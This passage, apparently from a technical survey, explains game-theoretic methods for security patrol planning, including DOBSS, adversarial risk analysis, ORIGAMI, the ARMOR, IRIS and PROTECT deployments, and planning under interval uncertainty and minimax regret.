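The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the defender and each of ten attacker types have ten actions, the program has 1,000 continuous variables, 100 yes-or-no variables and 620 constraints. The yes-or-no variables can still be set in ten billion ways, and in the worst case the software has to go through all of them. It usually avoids this by using branch and bound. It fixes a few choices, calculates the best payoff that any setting of the remaining choices could give, and rules out all those settings if it has already found a better payoff.

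### Experiments with DOBSS and ASAP

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a simulated robot that patrols two houses in some order while a robber picks one house to rob. The robber gets away if that house isn't on the route, and is more likely to be caught if the house comes early on the route. The robber types differ in how they value the goods and how much they fear getting caught. The researchers generated twenty random games for each setting and stopped any run after 30 minutes.

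Paruchuri and colleagues compared DOBSS with Conitzer and Sandholm's method, which they call multiple-LPs, and with their own earlier method, ASAP (Agent Security via Approximate Policies). ASAP allows only probabilities that are multiples of 1/k for some whole number k. They explain that this makes patrols easy to describe and carry out. For example, with k = 3, a guard might follow one route two days out of three.

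| Houses | Multiple-LPs | DOBSS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds | 14 types in under 0.1 seconds | 14 types in under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | at most 7 types in 30 minutes | 14 types in under 10 seconds | 14 types in under 10 seconds |
| 4 | at most 5 types in 30 minutes | 14 types within 400 seconds | 14 types within 500 seconds |

With five to seven houses, ASAP took 62 per cent longer than DOBSS on average. It also reported that no solution existed in more than 12 per cent of games with five houses and about 20 per cent with seven, though some of these runs had run out of time. Such reports must be wrong, because every robber has a best response to whatever the patrol does. When these failures are counted as zero, ASAP's plans were 13 per cent worse than the optimum with four houses.

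Even when ASAP works, rounding can increase the loss considerably. In the two-site game with p = 0.1, the optimal plan is c = 4/7, which loses 0.43. With k = 3, c must be a multiple of 1/3, and the best such plan is c = 2/3, which loses 0.63.

Paruchuri and colleagues also computed the Nash equilibrium that was best for the defender. It was as good for the defender as the best commitment with two and three houses but almost 8 per cent worse with four, and this difference is the defender's gain from commitment.

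The hardness result still applies to DOBSS. With seven houses, DOBSS exceeded the time limit on almost every game with more than eight attacker types. But it was fast enough for practical use and became the core of ARMOR, a program that schedules checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport.

In many cases, even an approximately optimal commitment is hard to find. *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) reports mostly negative results on approximation, but more success with learning a good commitment from the follower's responses.

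DOBSS also assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between actions chooses the one best for the defender. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for a defender who expects the attacker to choose the one worst for the defender.

### Where the prior comes from

All these methods take the prior as given. In the experiments, the researchers generated the robbers as random variations on one base case, so they knew the probabilities. A real defender has to estimate them from crime records, intelligence or expert opinion.

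The owner may learn little about a rare type from records of past attacks. Suppose the owner sets c = 0.66, so that ordinary thieves go to site 1 and commissioned thieves go to site 2. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2/63 of thieves are commissioned, the owner would have to see 93 attacks in a row on site 1. Under the safer plan, c = 0.57, just below 4/7, every thief goes to site 1, so the owner cannot learn who is commissioned from the choice of target.

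Fortunately, the owner doesn't need a precise prior here, only to know which side of 3 per cent it lies on.

A type missing from the list causes a larger problem. Under the plan c = 4/7, a thief who values site 2 at 4 will attack the records, and the expected loss is 20/7, or about 2.86. Adding this type to the list changes the best plan only if its probability is above 1/34, again about 3 per cent. Below that, the owner does best to keep the same plan and risk an occasional large loss. But a type left off the list has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by how well that type explains the evidence.

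### Whether the attacker must share the prior

Harsanyi's lottery requires all players to know the same prior, so their beliefs can differ only because they have seen different things. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi defended the common prior as the normal assumption, to be given up only for special reasons.

In security, it is hard to see why both sides would hold the same prior. The owner and the thieves have never discussed how common commissioned thieves are. If they move at the same time, a disagreement can increase the owner's expected loss. Suppose the owner correctly puts the share at 20 per cent and plays the equilibrium coverage of 4/7, while the thieves think it is 10 per cent and play the equilibrium for that. Then 7 attacks in 27 fall on site 2 instead of 1 in 6, and the owner's expected loss rises from 0.83 to 1.06.

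Commitment removes this problem, because a thief who can see that c is 4/7 doesn't need to know why the owner chose it. The owner's prior can therefore be a private opinion, but the owner must still know what each type of thief would do.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) proposed dropping the shared prior. Their approach is meant to support only the defender. The defender thinks through the attacker's problem to form its own probabilities for what the attacker will do, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

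In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain how to build the forecast. The defender puts probability distributions on the attacker's payoffs, on the attacker's beliefs about how an attack would turn out and, if the attacker can't see the defence, on the attacker's beliefs about what the defender will do. A computer draws many samples from these distributions and works out the attacker's best attack for each. The forecast probability of an attack is the share of samples in which it is best.

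The regress that Harsanyi wanted to avoid now returns, because to know what the attacker expects, the defender has to ask what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Banks and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no further information, and use a deliberately vague distribution there. They cite evidence that people seldom reason more than two levels deep outside highly structured games such as chess.

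Their method also covers uncertainty about how the attacker decides, which they call concept uncertainty. Suppose all thieves are ordinary, but a share w of them ignore the guard and pick a site by tossing a coin. For c up to 2/3, the owner's expected loss is

(1 − w)(1 − c) + w(0.5 + 2c).

This decreases as c increases if w is below a third, and increases if w is above a third. The owner should keep c = 2/3 unless more than a third of thieves are careless, in which case the guard should stay at site 2. A Bayesian game could also include the careless thieves as a type with equal payoffs everywhere, but it would need a rule other than breaking ties in the defender's favour.

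When the attacker can watch the defence and responds optimally, adversarial risk analysis is much the same calculation as a Bayesian Stackelberg game with a private prior. The two differ more when both sides move at once. In equilibrium, one attack in six then falls on site 2. Under adversarial risk analysis, an owner who forecasts one in ten should always guard site 1 and expect to lose 0.5, and an owner who forecasts one in five should always guard site 2. The owner is willing to randomise between the sites only if the forecast is exactly one in six, so any other forecast leads the owner to always guard one site.

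A thief who can reproduce the owner's reasoning will then know where the guard is. If the guard is always at site 1, the loss from an attack on the records is 5, six times what the maximin plan would guarantee. Harsanyi made a broader objection in 1982, in reply to a proposal by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey that players should simply act on their own probabilities for what opponents will do. He argued that this ignores useful information if the opponent is known to be rational, and that the purpose of game theory is to work out what to expect from a rational opponent.

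Defenders of the approach answer that real attackers are not so rational. Banks and colleagues point to behavioural experiments in which people don't act as game theory prescribes, and say that using game theory tends to lead to expensive protection against opponents more ruthless and calculating than real ones. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* cites a review of bioterrorism assessment for the US National Academy of Sciences that criticised conventional risk analysis for ignoring the attacker's intentions and game theory for relying on doubtful assumptions about common knowledge.

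Banks and colleagues concede that none of their criticisms of game theory is decisive and that their own methods take considerable effort. They also report that their solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria, because their methods use distributions for the attacker's payoffs, while an equilibrium uses single estimates. This is a fair criticism of ordinary Nash equilibrium, but Bayesian games also use distributions. The choice between their methods and a Bayesian game depends mostly on whether the attacker is likely to anticipate the defender's reasoning, as an intelligence service might but a burglar probably wouldn't.

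### Updating the prior: virtual power plants

A defender who meets the same attacker repeatedly can start with a rough prior and improve it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that control many small power sources, such as rooftop solar panels, as if they were one power station. Such a company usually doesn't have a map of the grid its devices are connected to, so it can't check their readings against a full model.

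The company makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the voltage at others responds as expected. If it doesn't, someone may be tampering with the data. Larger changes are easier to detect but put more strain on the equipment, so the company has to decide how large to make them.

The attacker's type consists of the kind of attack (false voltage readings, altered commands or blocked messages), how aggressive and stealthy it is, and when and how quickly it begins. After each round, the defender updates its probabilities for these types. It then solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game to get a recommended size for the next changes, and a reinforcement learning program adjusts it to current conditions.

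Algikar and colleagues simulated attackers whose habits changed over time and measured how well the defence identified the kind of attack. The table gives these scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over ten runs, for two common learning algorithms on standard test grids with 13 and 123 connection points.

| Learning algorithm | 13 points, with game | 13 points, without | 123 points, with game | 123 points, without |
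|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

They conclude that adding the game consistently beats learning alone, but their results support this only for TD3. With PPO, the version with the game scored lower on both grids and in all four tests in which the grid's layout changed. Scores also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.24. A defence that made random changes, with no model of the attacker, scored 0.61 on the smaller grid and 0.50 on the larger one.

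The simulated attacks all came from the three kinds on the defender's list, so the experiments don't show what happens when the true type is missing. Algikar and colleagues do prove a limit on how much uncertainty about the attacker can cost. On average, the shortfall is at most

L_θ √(tr Σ) + L²/λ,

where Σ measures the spread of the defender's belief, λ is the weight that ties the learning program to the game's recommendation, and L_θ and L limit how quickly payoffs can change with the attacker's type and the defender's action.

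This bound is weaker than it looks. It averages over the defender's own belief, so a defender who is confident but wrong gets a small bound. The shortfall also compares a fully informed defender's payoff with what the chosen defence would earn against the attacker the defender expects, when it should use the one who actually comes. If an owner expects an ordinary thief but meets a commissioned one, the comparison is between a loss of 0.43 and one of 0.33, although the owner actually loses 3.33.

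## Stackelberg security games: guarding many targets with few resources

The guard in the two-site game can stand in only two places, but 10 guards can be placed among 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, and DOBSS would need payoffs for every one. Stackelberg security games avoid this by making payoff assumptions that usually fit the protection of buildings, vehicles and people.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a defender who has many targets to protect and fewer resources, such as guards, dogs or checkpoints. The attacker strikes one target. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if the target is covered when attacked and one if it isn't. In the paper's example, an attack on a covered target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an uncovered target gives the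 defender −20 and the attacker 30. Most results also assume that covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

### Coverage instead of assignments

These payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is covered. A bomb in an unguarded Terminal 1 does the same damage whether the nearest officer is in Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. The defender can therefore describe its plan with one coverage probability per target, which takes 100 probabilities instead of 17 trillion, and the game needs only 400 payoffs.

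The guards still need orders for each day. If no target's coverage is above 1 and the coverages add up to the number of guards, some random mix of assignments achieves those coverages. Suppose two guards should cover three sites with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Lay the probabilities end to end on a line, so that site 1 runs from 0 to 0.8, site 2 from 0.8 to 1.5 and site 3 from 1.5 to 2. Then draw a random number between 0 and 1, and send one guard to the site at that point and the other to the site 1 further along. The guards go to sites 1 and 2 with probability 0.5, to 1 and 3 with probability 0.3 and to 2 and 3 with probability 0.2, which gives each site the right coverage. The guards never end up at the same site, because no site's segment is longer than 1.

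In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) timed the methods on random games with 15 targets and five resources. A program that worked with coverage took 0.04 seconds on average, while DOBSS took 11.7 seconds.

Coverage is no longer enough if the result depends on more than the attacked target. For example, an attacker might see one guard on the day of the attack and infer where the others are.

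### Schedules and routes

Coverage probabilities are also harder to use when one resource has to protect several targets together. An air marshal flies a tour of flights that ends where it began, so covering the outbound flight means covering the return flight too. Kiekintveld and colleagues describe a single marshal who can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. This marshal cannot cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering flight 2, because flight 2 is on both tours.

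Their program for such cases, ERASER-C, chooses a probability for each tour and adds these up to get the coverage of each flight. For some sets of tours, no schedule can achieve the resulting coverage. Suppose there are six flights in two groups of three, and a marshal can fly any two flights from the same group. If each of the six possible tours has probability 1/2, the probabilities add up to three marshals and every flight appears to have coverage 1. But three marshals cannot cover all six flights on the same day, because each group needs two marshals.

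Kiekintveld and colleagues acknowledged this problem and reported that simple heuristics came close to the desired coverage on realistic flight data. Later algorithms handle arbitrary tours by working with whole joint assignments, which they generate only as needed.

### Lowering the attacker's best payoff

The attack set consists of the targets that give the attacker its highest expected payoff, given the defender's coverage. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the attacker strikes the target in this set that is best for the defender.

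Kiekintveld and colleagues use the attack set in a fast algorithm called ORIGAMI. The algorithm starts with no coverage and covers the attacker's favourite target until the second favourite is equally attractive. It then covers both, keeping them equally attractive, until they are no better than the third, and so on until the resources run out. To bring the attacker's expected payoff at a target down to k, the coverage must be

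c = (U_u − k) / (U_u − U_c),

where U_u and U_c are the attacker's payoffs at that target when it is uncovered and covered.

Suppose one guard protects three sites worth 8, 6 and 3 to the attacker, who gets 0 for attacking a guarded site. The formula then becomes c = 1 − k/U_u.

| Attacker's best payoff | Coverage of site 1 | Coverage of site 2 | Coverage of site 3 | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
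| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 24/7 (about 3.43) | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 9/8 |

Lowering the attacker's best payoff to 3 would take more than one guard, so the algorithm stops at 24/7. Site 3 gets no coverage because the attacker prefers the other two sites even when site 3 is unguarded. With a second guard, site 3 would join the attack set and the attacker's best payoff would fall to 1.6.

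The algorithm also stops if a target reaches full coverage. For example, if an attacker caught at site 1 still gained 5 from the publicity, no number of guards could reduce the attacker's expected gain there below 5, so there would be no point in making the other sites less attractive than that.

The algorithm never uses the defender's payoffs. In the two-site game, it first covers site 1 half the time, which lowers the attacker's expected payoff there from 4 to 2, the same as at site 2. It then divides the rest of the guard's time so that the two payoffs stay equal, which gives c = 2/3 as before. The defender wants as much coverage as possible on the attacked target, but extra coverage there sends the attacker elsewhere unless the other attractive targets also get more. Lowering the attacker's best payoff as far as possible therefore gives each target in the attack set the most coverage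 it can have while remaining the attacker's choice. The defender's payoffs only determine which of these targets it prefers to have attacked.

This makes the plan very dependent on the attacker's payoffs. Suppose that the defender loses 2, 7 and 10 from successful attacks on sites 1, 2 and 3. With the coverage above, the defender loses 0.86 on average from an attack on site 1. If site 3 is worth 4 to the attacker instead of 3, the attacker goes there and the defender loses 10 every time. A defender who had put the value at 4 would have covered the sites with probabilities 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13, and would expect to lose 0.92. Guarding site 3 one day in thirteen thus adds only 0.06 to the expected loss, but ORIGAMI leaves the site uncovered if its input is 3. The maximin plan limits the expected loss to 4.12 whatever the attacker's payoffs are.

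### Whether the attacker watches first

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the coverage. Korzhyk and colleagues give some evidence that terrorists do their research, citing a terrorist manual which shows that much of the information for planning attacks comes from public sources. But watching takes time and risks arrest, and undercover officers are hard to count, so an attacker may decide not to watch at all.

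Whether the attacker can see the coverage often makes no difference to the defender's best coverage, because a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy when guards can cover any subset of their targets and the attacker strikes only once. Korzhyk and colleagues proved this by comparing the game with a zero-sum game in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. When the attacker can't see the coverage, the value of extra coverage at a target is the probability of an attack there times the harm the coverage would prevent. If the attack probabilities are rescaled to account for the different harms in the two games, the defender prefers the same coverages in both. So the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, and ORIGAMI finds such a strategy.

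The comparison also shows that Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable, meaning that a defender's strategy from one equilibrium and an attacker's strategy from another still form an equilibrium. This isn't true of games in general. For example, the two drivers on a narrow road crash if each follows a different equilibrium. In a security game, the defender can't choose the "wrong" equilibrium, so it avoids this problem, though its payoff may still depend on which one the attacker chooses. In one of the paper's examples, the same coverage gives the defender 1 in one equilibrium and 2/3 in another.

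The condition about subsets matters. In another example, one guard must cover either both targets 1 and 2 or both targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to attack target 3 or 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender, if covered** | 10 | −2 |
| **Defender, if uncovered** | 9 | −3 |
| **Attacker, if covered** | 2 | 3 |
| **Attacker, if uncovered** | 5 | 4 |

If the attacker is watching, the guard should cover the first pair only half the time, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 9.5. More coverage would make target 1 less attractive to the attacker than target 2, and the defender much prefers an attack on target 1. If the attacker isn't watching, leaving the first pair unguarded doesn't influence the attack, so the guard should always cover it. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. A guard who could cover target 2 alone would avoid this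 dilemma by always covering target 2 and covering target 1 two thirds of the time.

Air marshals can't easily cover only some of the flights on a tour. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a marshal could in principle travel as a civilian on the other flights, but would have to sit through a hijacking without intervening, and the attacker would have to believe this. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to air marshals, even though their agency has the most reason to doubt that attackers know its coverage, because marshals work undercover.

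The problem may be rare in practice. The researchers generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack and tours of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in under 6 per cent of games, and in none when there were many possible tours. Because the payoffs were random, these results do not show how often the problem arises with real flight schedules.

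### Attackers who strike several targets

The agreement fails much more often when the attacker can strike two or three targets at once, even if guards can cover any single target. For example, a defender might have one guard for three sites, one of which is a chemical plant, and face an attacker who can strike two of the sites. If the plant is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, because a guard can do little once the attack begins. If either of the other sites is attacked, the defender loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker gains 3 from striking the plant if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and gains 2 from striking each of the other sites if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

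If the attacker is watching, the best plan covers the plant two thirds of the time and each of the other two sites one sixth. This makes all three equally attractive, so by the tie-breaking rule the attacker doesn't attack the plant, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding the plant can't deter an attack there and would prevent only 1 unit of damage. The Nash plan therefore never guards the plant, and the defender loses 12.5.

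Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what a defender should do when the Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ. They propose a game in which the attacker sees the coverage with some known probability. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy in this game for any value of that probability. Otherwise, the best strategy may be neither, and they had no efficient way to find it.

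The chemical plant example suggests a rough answer, because one mistake is much worse than the other. If the attacker isn't watching and plays its Nash strategy, the defender loses 12.83 with the Stackelberg plan and 12.5 with the Nash plan. If the attacker is watching, the defender loses 5 with the Stackelberg plan and 12.5 with the Nash plan. The Stackelberg plan is therefore the better of the two if there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that the attacker is watching.

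This comparison covers only attackers who know the coverage exactly and attackers who know nothing about it. An attacker who watches for a few days has partial knowledge, and in the two-site game such an attacker caused more than twice the expected loss that either of the other two caused.

### ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT

Three American agencies have used these games to schedule patrols. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe ARMOR in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. Airport police began using it in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November 2007 to send bomb-sniffing dogs to its eight terminals. The Federal Air Marshal Service started using a related program, IRIS, for some international flights in October 2009. The Coast Guard began scheduling boat patrols in Boston with PROTECT in April 2011.

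ARMOR solves a separate game for each time slot. Its largest game for the dogs had 784 possible police actions and eight targets. The police wanted at least four types of attacker, ranging from well-funded terrorists to amateurs, so ARMOR used DOBSS to solve the resulting Bayesian game. (This also means that the result about observation doesn't fully cover ARMOR, because Stackelberg and Nash coverage can differ when there are several types.)

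The payoffs for each road depend on how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker in that road's traffic, how much damage an attack from there could do and which type of attacker is involved. Security experts supplied formulas that calculate payoffs from conditions such as passenger numbers, so officers don't have to enter new payoffs each day. Jain and colleagues couldn't get the attackers' payoffs from the attackers, so they used experts' estimates based on intelligence. The game isn't zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may value the publicity.

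IRIS needed far more payoffs. One test covered 2,571 flights in a week, and entering four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 numbers. The designers instead asked officials to rate attributes of flights and calculated the payoffs from the ratings, which took only 114 entries regardless of the number of flights. This makes the model practical, but an error in one attribute affects every flight that shares it.

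For PROTECT, a contractor's risk analysts valued targets in the port by the economic damage, injuries and deaths that an attack could cause. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity, so they didn't need to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. This choice also assumes that the attacker cares about the same things as the analysts. Unlike the two earlier systems, PROTECT allows for attackers who don't always choose their best target.

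A boat passes many targets on one trip, so PROTECT chooses among whole patrols. A patrol starts and ends at the base, has a time limit and includes an activity in each area it visits. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attack. If an activity has a 50% chance of stopping an attack on a target, and the Coast Guard gets 150 for stopping it and −50 otherwise, the Coast Guard's expected payoff from the attack is 50.

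The first version let boats travel between almost any two targets, which required travel times for hundreds of pairs and seemed to micromanage the crews. The designers then grouped nearby targets into areas. They also merged patrols that visited the same areas in a different order if the most effective activity in each area was the same, and dropped any patrol if another did at least as well everywhere.

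Officers similarly disliked ARMOR's first dog-patrol schedules, which were very detailed, and preferred ones that left them some discretion. Officers could also force or forbid a checkpoint at a given time, and the program warned them if a change would distort the probabilities too much. Jain and colleagues report that officers chose not to change the schedules.

The systems spread during their first few years. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, mentions another program, GUARDS, which the Transportation Security Administration was evaluating at an undisclosed airport. New York's port adopted PROTECT in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

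### What the evaluations measured

The clearest numbers come from simulations. In four games built from the airport's own data, the police averaged a payoff of −1.47 when they spread six dog teams evenly over the terminals. Under the Stackelberg plan, they averaged 1.11 with three teams and 4.41 with six. In simulations of air marshals that used real flights but invented payoffs, an even spread did 19 per cent worse than the Stackelberg plan in the largest region tested.

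These comparisons show how much the plan gains from weighting the targets, assuming the model is right. They don't test that assumption, because the simulated attackers have the same payoffs that the program used to optimize the plan, so no other plan could have scored higher.

Comparing ARMOR with the airport's earlier practice is more informative. Police had rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, and never used the same road two days running. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched for patterns for up to 100 days. The attacker could predict the old kind of schedule better than ARMOR's, so the police did worse with it. ARMOR's advantage here depends less on the experts' payoffs, because an attacker doesn't need unusual preferences to exploit a pattern.

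Police at the checkpoints detected 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, and they also found more firearms. But the number of checkpoints changed over the period, and Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions. Drivers carrying drugs or guns also differ from the attackers in the model, since most of them probably never studied the checkpoints.

The agencies were satisfied with these systems. A senior airport police officer told a congressional committee in 2008 that the airport was safer than 18 months earlier, and gave ARMOR part of the credit. The air marshals ran a confidential evaluation of IRIS and then began a pilot. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013) reports that the Coast Guard judged PROTECT a success in Boston. As part of the evaluation there, a team of mock attackers compared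 the patrols before and after PROTECT. Such a team can judge whether patrols have become harder to predict, but it has to guess what a real attacker would want.

Jain and colleagues explain why they didn't run a controlled trial. It would have required police to alternate between the old and new methods for six months or a year, and the number of travellers, the economy and the attackers to stay the same throughout. Attackers who noticed the alternation would also have behaved differently from attackers facing either method alone. Serious attacks on any one airport are so rare that even a perfect trial might have recorded none.

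The experts' estimates of attackers' payoffs therefore remained largely untested. Pita and colleagues did vary the probabilities of the attacker types. With two types, the best checkpoint plan stayed the same as the share of one type went from 10 to 90 per cent. But they kept each type's payoffs fixed, and in the example with three sites, changing a payoff from 3 to 4 raised the defender's loss from 0.86 to 10.

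## Attacker payoffs known only within bounds

ARMOR needed experts to estimate a single number for each of the attacker's payoffs. Many experts would find it easier to give a range. The owner of the records office may not know whether the records are worth 2 or 2.1 to a thief, but may be sure they are worth between 1 and 3. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) showed how to plan with such ranges.

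The defender knows its own payoffs exactly but knows only a minimum and maximum for each of the attacker's payoffs, with no probabilities for the values in between. The attacker knows its true payoffs, sees the coverage and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender wants the coverage that gives the best result under the most damaging attacker payoffs within the ranges. This is less pessimistic than the maximin plan, which prepares for every possible attack, because the defender can ignore an attack that no attacker with payoffs in these ranges would choose.

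### The potential attack set

For a given coverage, each target has a range of expected payoffs for the attacker. If target t has coverage c_t, the top of its range is

v_max(t) = c_t A_c,max(t) + (1 − c_t) A_u,max(t),

where A_c,max and A_u,max are the highest payoffs the attacker might get there when the target is covered and uncovered. The bottom of the range, v_min(t), uses the lowest payoffs in the same way.

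For a given defence, let v_min(t) and v_max(t) be the attacker's lowest and highest possible expected payoffs from striking target t, and let R be the highest v_min of any target. The attacker can always expect at least R, so it will never strike a target whose v_max is below R. Any other target could be its best choice, if its payoffs there are as high as possible and its payoffs elsewhere are as low as possible. The targets with v_max(t) ≥ R make up the potential attack set, and the defender maximizes its own lowest expected payoff over this set. The set includes targets whose v_max equals R, so the defender doesn't rely on the attacker breaking ties in its favour.

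In the two-site game, let site 1 be worth 4 to the thief and site 2 between 1 and 3. If the guard is at site 1 with probability c, the thief's expected payoff is 4(1 − c) at site 1 and between c and 3c at site 2. When c is below 4/7, 3c is less than 4(1 − c), so every possible thief goes to site 1 and the owner's expected loss is 1 − c. When c is 4/7 or more, some thieves might choose site 2, and the owner's worst-case expected loss is 5c, which is at least about 2.86. The owner's best plan is to set c just below 4/7.

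| What the owner knows about site 2's value to the thief | Coverage of site 1 | Guaranteed limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| It is between 1 and 3 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Nothing | 1/6 | 5/6 |

A fairly rough range therefore gives the owner about four fifths of the benefit of exact knowledge. Only the top of the range matters here, because the danger is that the thief values site 2 more than expected. If site 1's value is also uncertain, say between 3 and 5, the bottom of site 1's range matters too. The owner then has to plan as if both sites were worth 3, so he splits the guard's time evenly and accepts a loss of 1/2.

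### Finding the best coverage

Optimizing directly is hard with many targets because the potential attack set changes with the coverage. Kiekintveld and his co-authors instead use binary search, as BRLP did, to find the highest payoff D that the defender can guarantee with the available guards.

To guarantee D, the defender must deal with every target in one of two ways. It can guard the target well enough that an attack there still leaves it with D. If its payoffs at the target are U when uncovered and C when covered, it expects U + c(C − U), so it needs

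c ≥ (D − U) / (C − U).

Or it can keep the target out of the potential attack set by pushing v_max below R, which requires

c > (A_u,max − R) / (A_u,max − A_c,max).

If a formula gives a negative number, the target needs no coverage. (The 2013 paper prints 1 minus each of these fractions, which would give the least coverage to the targets that need the most. The slip probably comes from an earlier version, Kiekintveld and Kreinovich (2011), in *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, where covered payoffs are always 0. The first fraction then simplifies to 1 − D/U, so the "1 −" is correct there.)

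R depends on the coverage, but some target always sets it, so the algorithm tries each target as the one that sets R. It gives this target just enough coverage to secure D, since any more would lower R and make the others harder to exclude. Every other target gets the smaller of the two amounts above, or more if its v_min would otherwise exceed R. If the total coverage is within the number of guards for at least one choice of target, the defender can guarantee D.

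For example, the owner of the two sites might check whether a loss of 0.5 is achievable. Site 1 needs coverage of 0.5, which leaves the thief expecting R = 2 there. Coverage of just over 1/3 is then enough to make site 2 unattractive, although limiting the loss from an attack there to 0.5 would take 0.9. The total is about 0.83, which is within one guard's time. A loss of 0.4 would take coverage of 0.6 at site 1 and 0.47 at site 2, which is more than one guard's time. The search continues between 0.4 and 0.5 and converges to 3/7.

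The algorithm's running time is on the order of n² log(1/ε), where n is the number of targets and ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error requires only one more check. In tests on random games with 10,000 targets, the algorithm took half the time that an exact integer program needed for 300 targets.

The ORIGAMI plan for sites worth 8, 6 and 3 to the attacker failed badly when one value was slightly wrong, and the interval plan also avoids this failure. If each value may be off by up to 1 in either direction, the best plan covers the sites with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. Its expected loss is at most about 1.07, only 0.21 more than if the values were known exactly.

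### Intervals compared with Bayesian solvers

A Bayesian defender would assign each payoff a probability distribution instead of a range. Continuous distributions give infinitely many attacker types, and no exact algorithm exists for this case. One approximate method, Greedy Monte Carlo, draws thousands of attacker types at random and adds coverage in small steps wherever it helps the defender most.

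Kiekintveld and colleagues tested whether their faster algorithm could replace such methods. They replaced each distribution by an interval around its mean, with a width proportional to its standard deviation. They generated 300 random games in each of three classes: uniform distributions, normal distributions with equal spreads, and normal distributions with varying spreads. The smaller games had 15 targets and three guards. They scored each plan against 100,000 attackers drawn from the true distributions.

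The interval method produced the best plans with uniform distributions, but Greedy Monte Carlo did slightly better with normal distributions, mainly when the payoffs were very uncertain. Greedy Monte Carlo's more accurate setting, with 10,000 sampled attackers, became slow as the number of targets grew. A plan that treated the mean payoffs as exact did badly in every class.

The comparison slightly favours the interval method, because the researchers tried eight interval widths in each setting and kept the best, while they ran Greedy Monte Carlo with two fixed configurations. The more uncertain the payoffs were, the narrower the best intervals tended to be relative to the spread. This suggests that a defender who cares about average results shouldn't prepare for every possible payoff.

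### Minimax regret

The worst-case rule can give up a lot to make the worst case slightly better. If plan A always loses 5, and plan B loses 0 or 6 depending on what the attacker wants, a defender following the rule chooses plan A.

| | Loss if the attacker is of the first kind | Loss if it is of the second kind | Greatest loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
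| **Plan B** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Under the worst-case rule, the defender chooses plan A, because its worst-case loss is 5 and plan B's is 6. Regret is the difference between what a plan loses and what the best plan for that attacker would have lost. Plan A's regret can reach 5, because it can lose 5 to an attacker against whom the best plan would have lost nothing. Plan B's regret is never more than 1, so the defender chooses B under the minimax regret rule.

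Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) brought this rule to security games in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*. They argued that worst-case plans are too conservative. In their example, one guard protects three targets, and the defender knows only that the attacker's payoff is between 0 and 10 at an uncovered target and between −4 and 0 at a covered one.

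| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered | Coverage under the worst-case rule | Coverage under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

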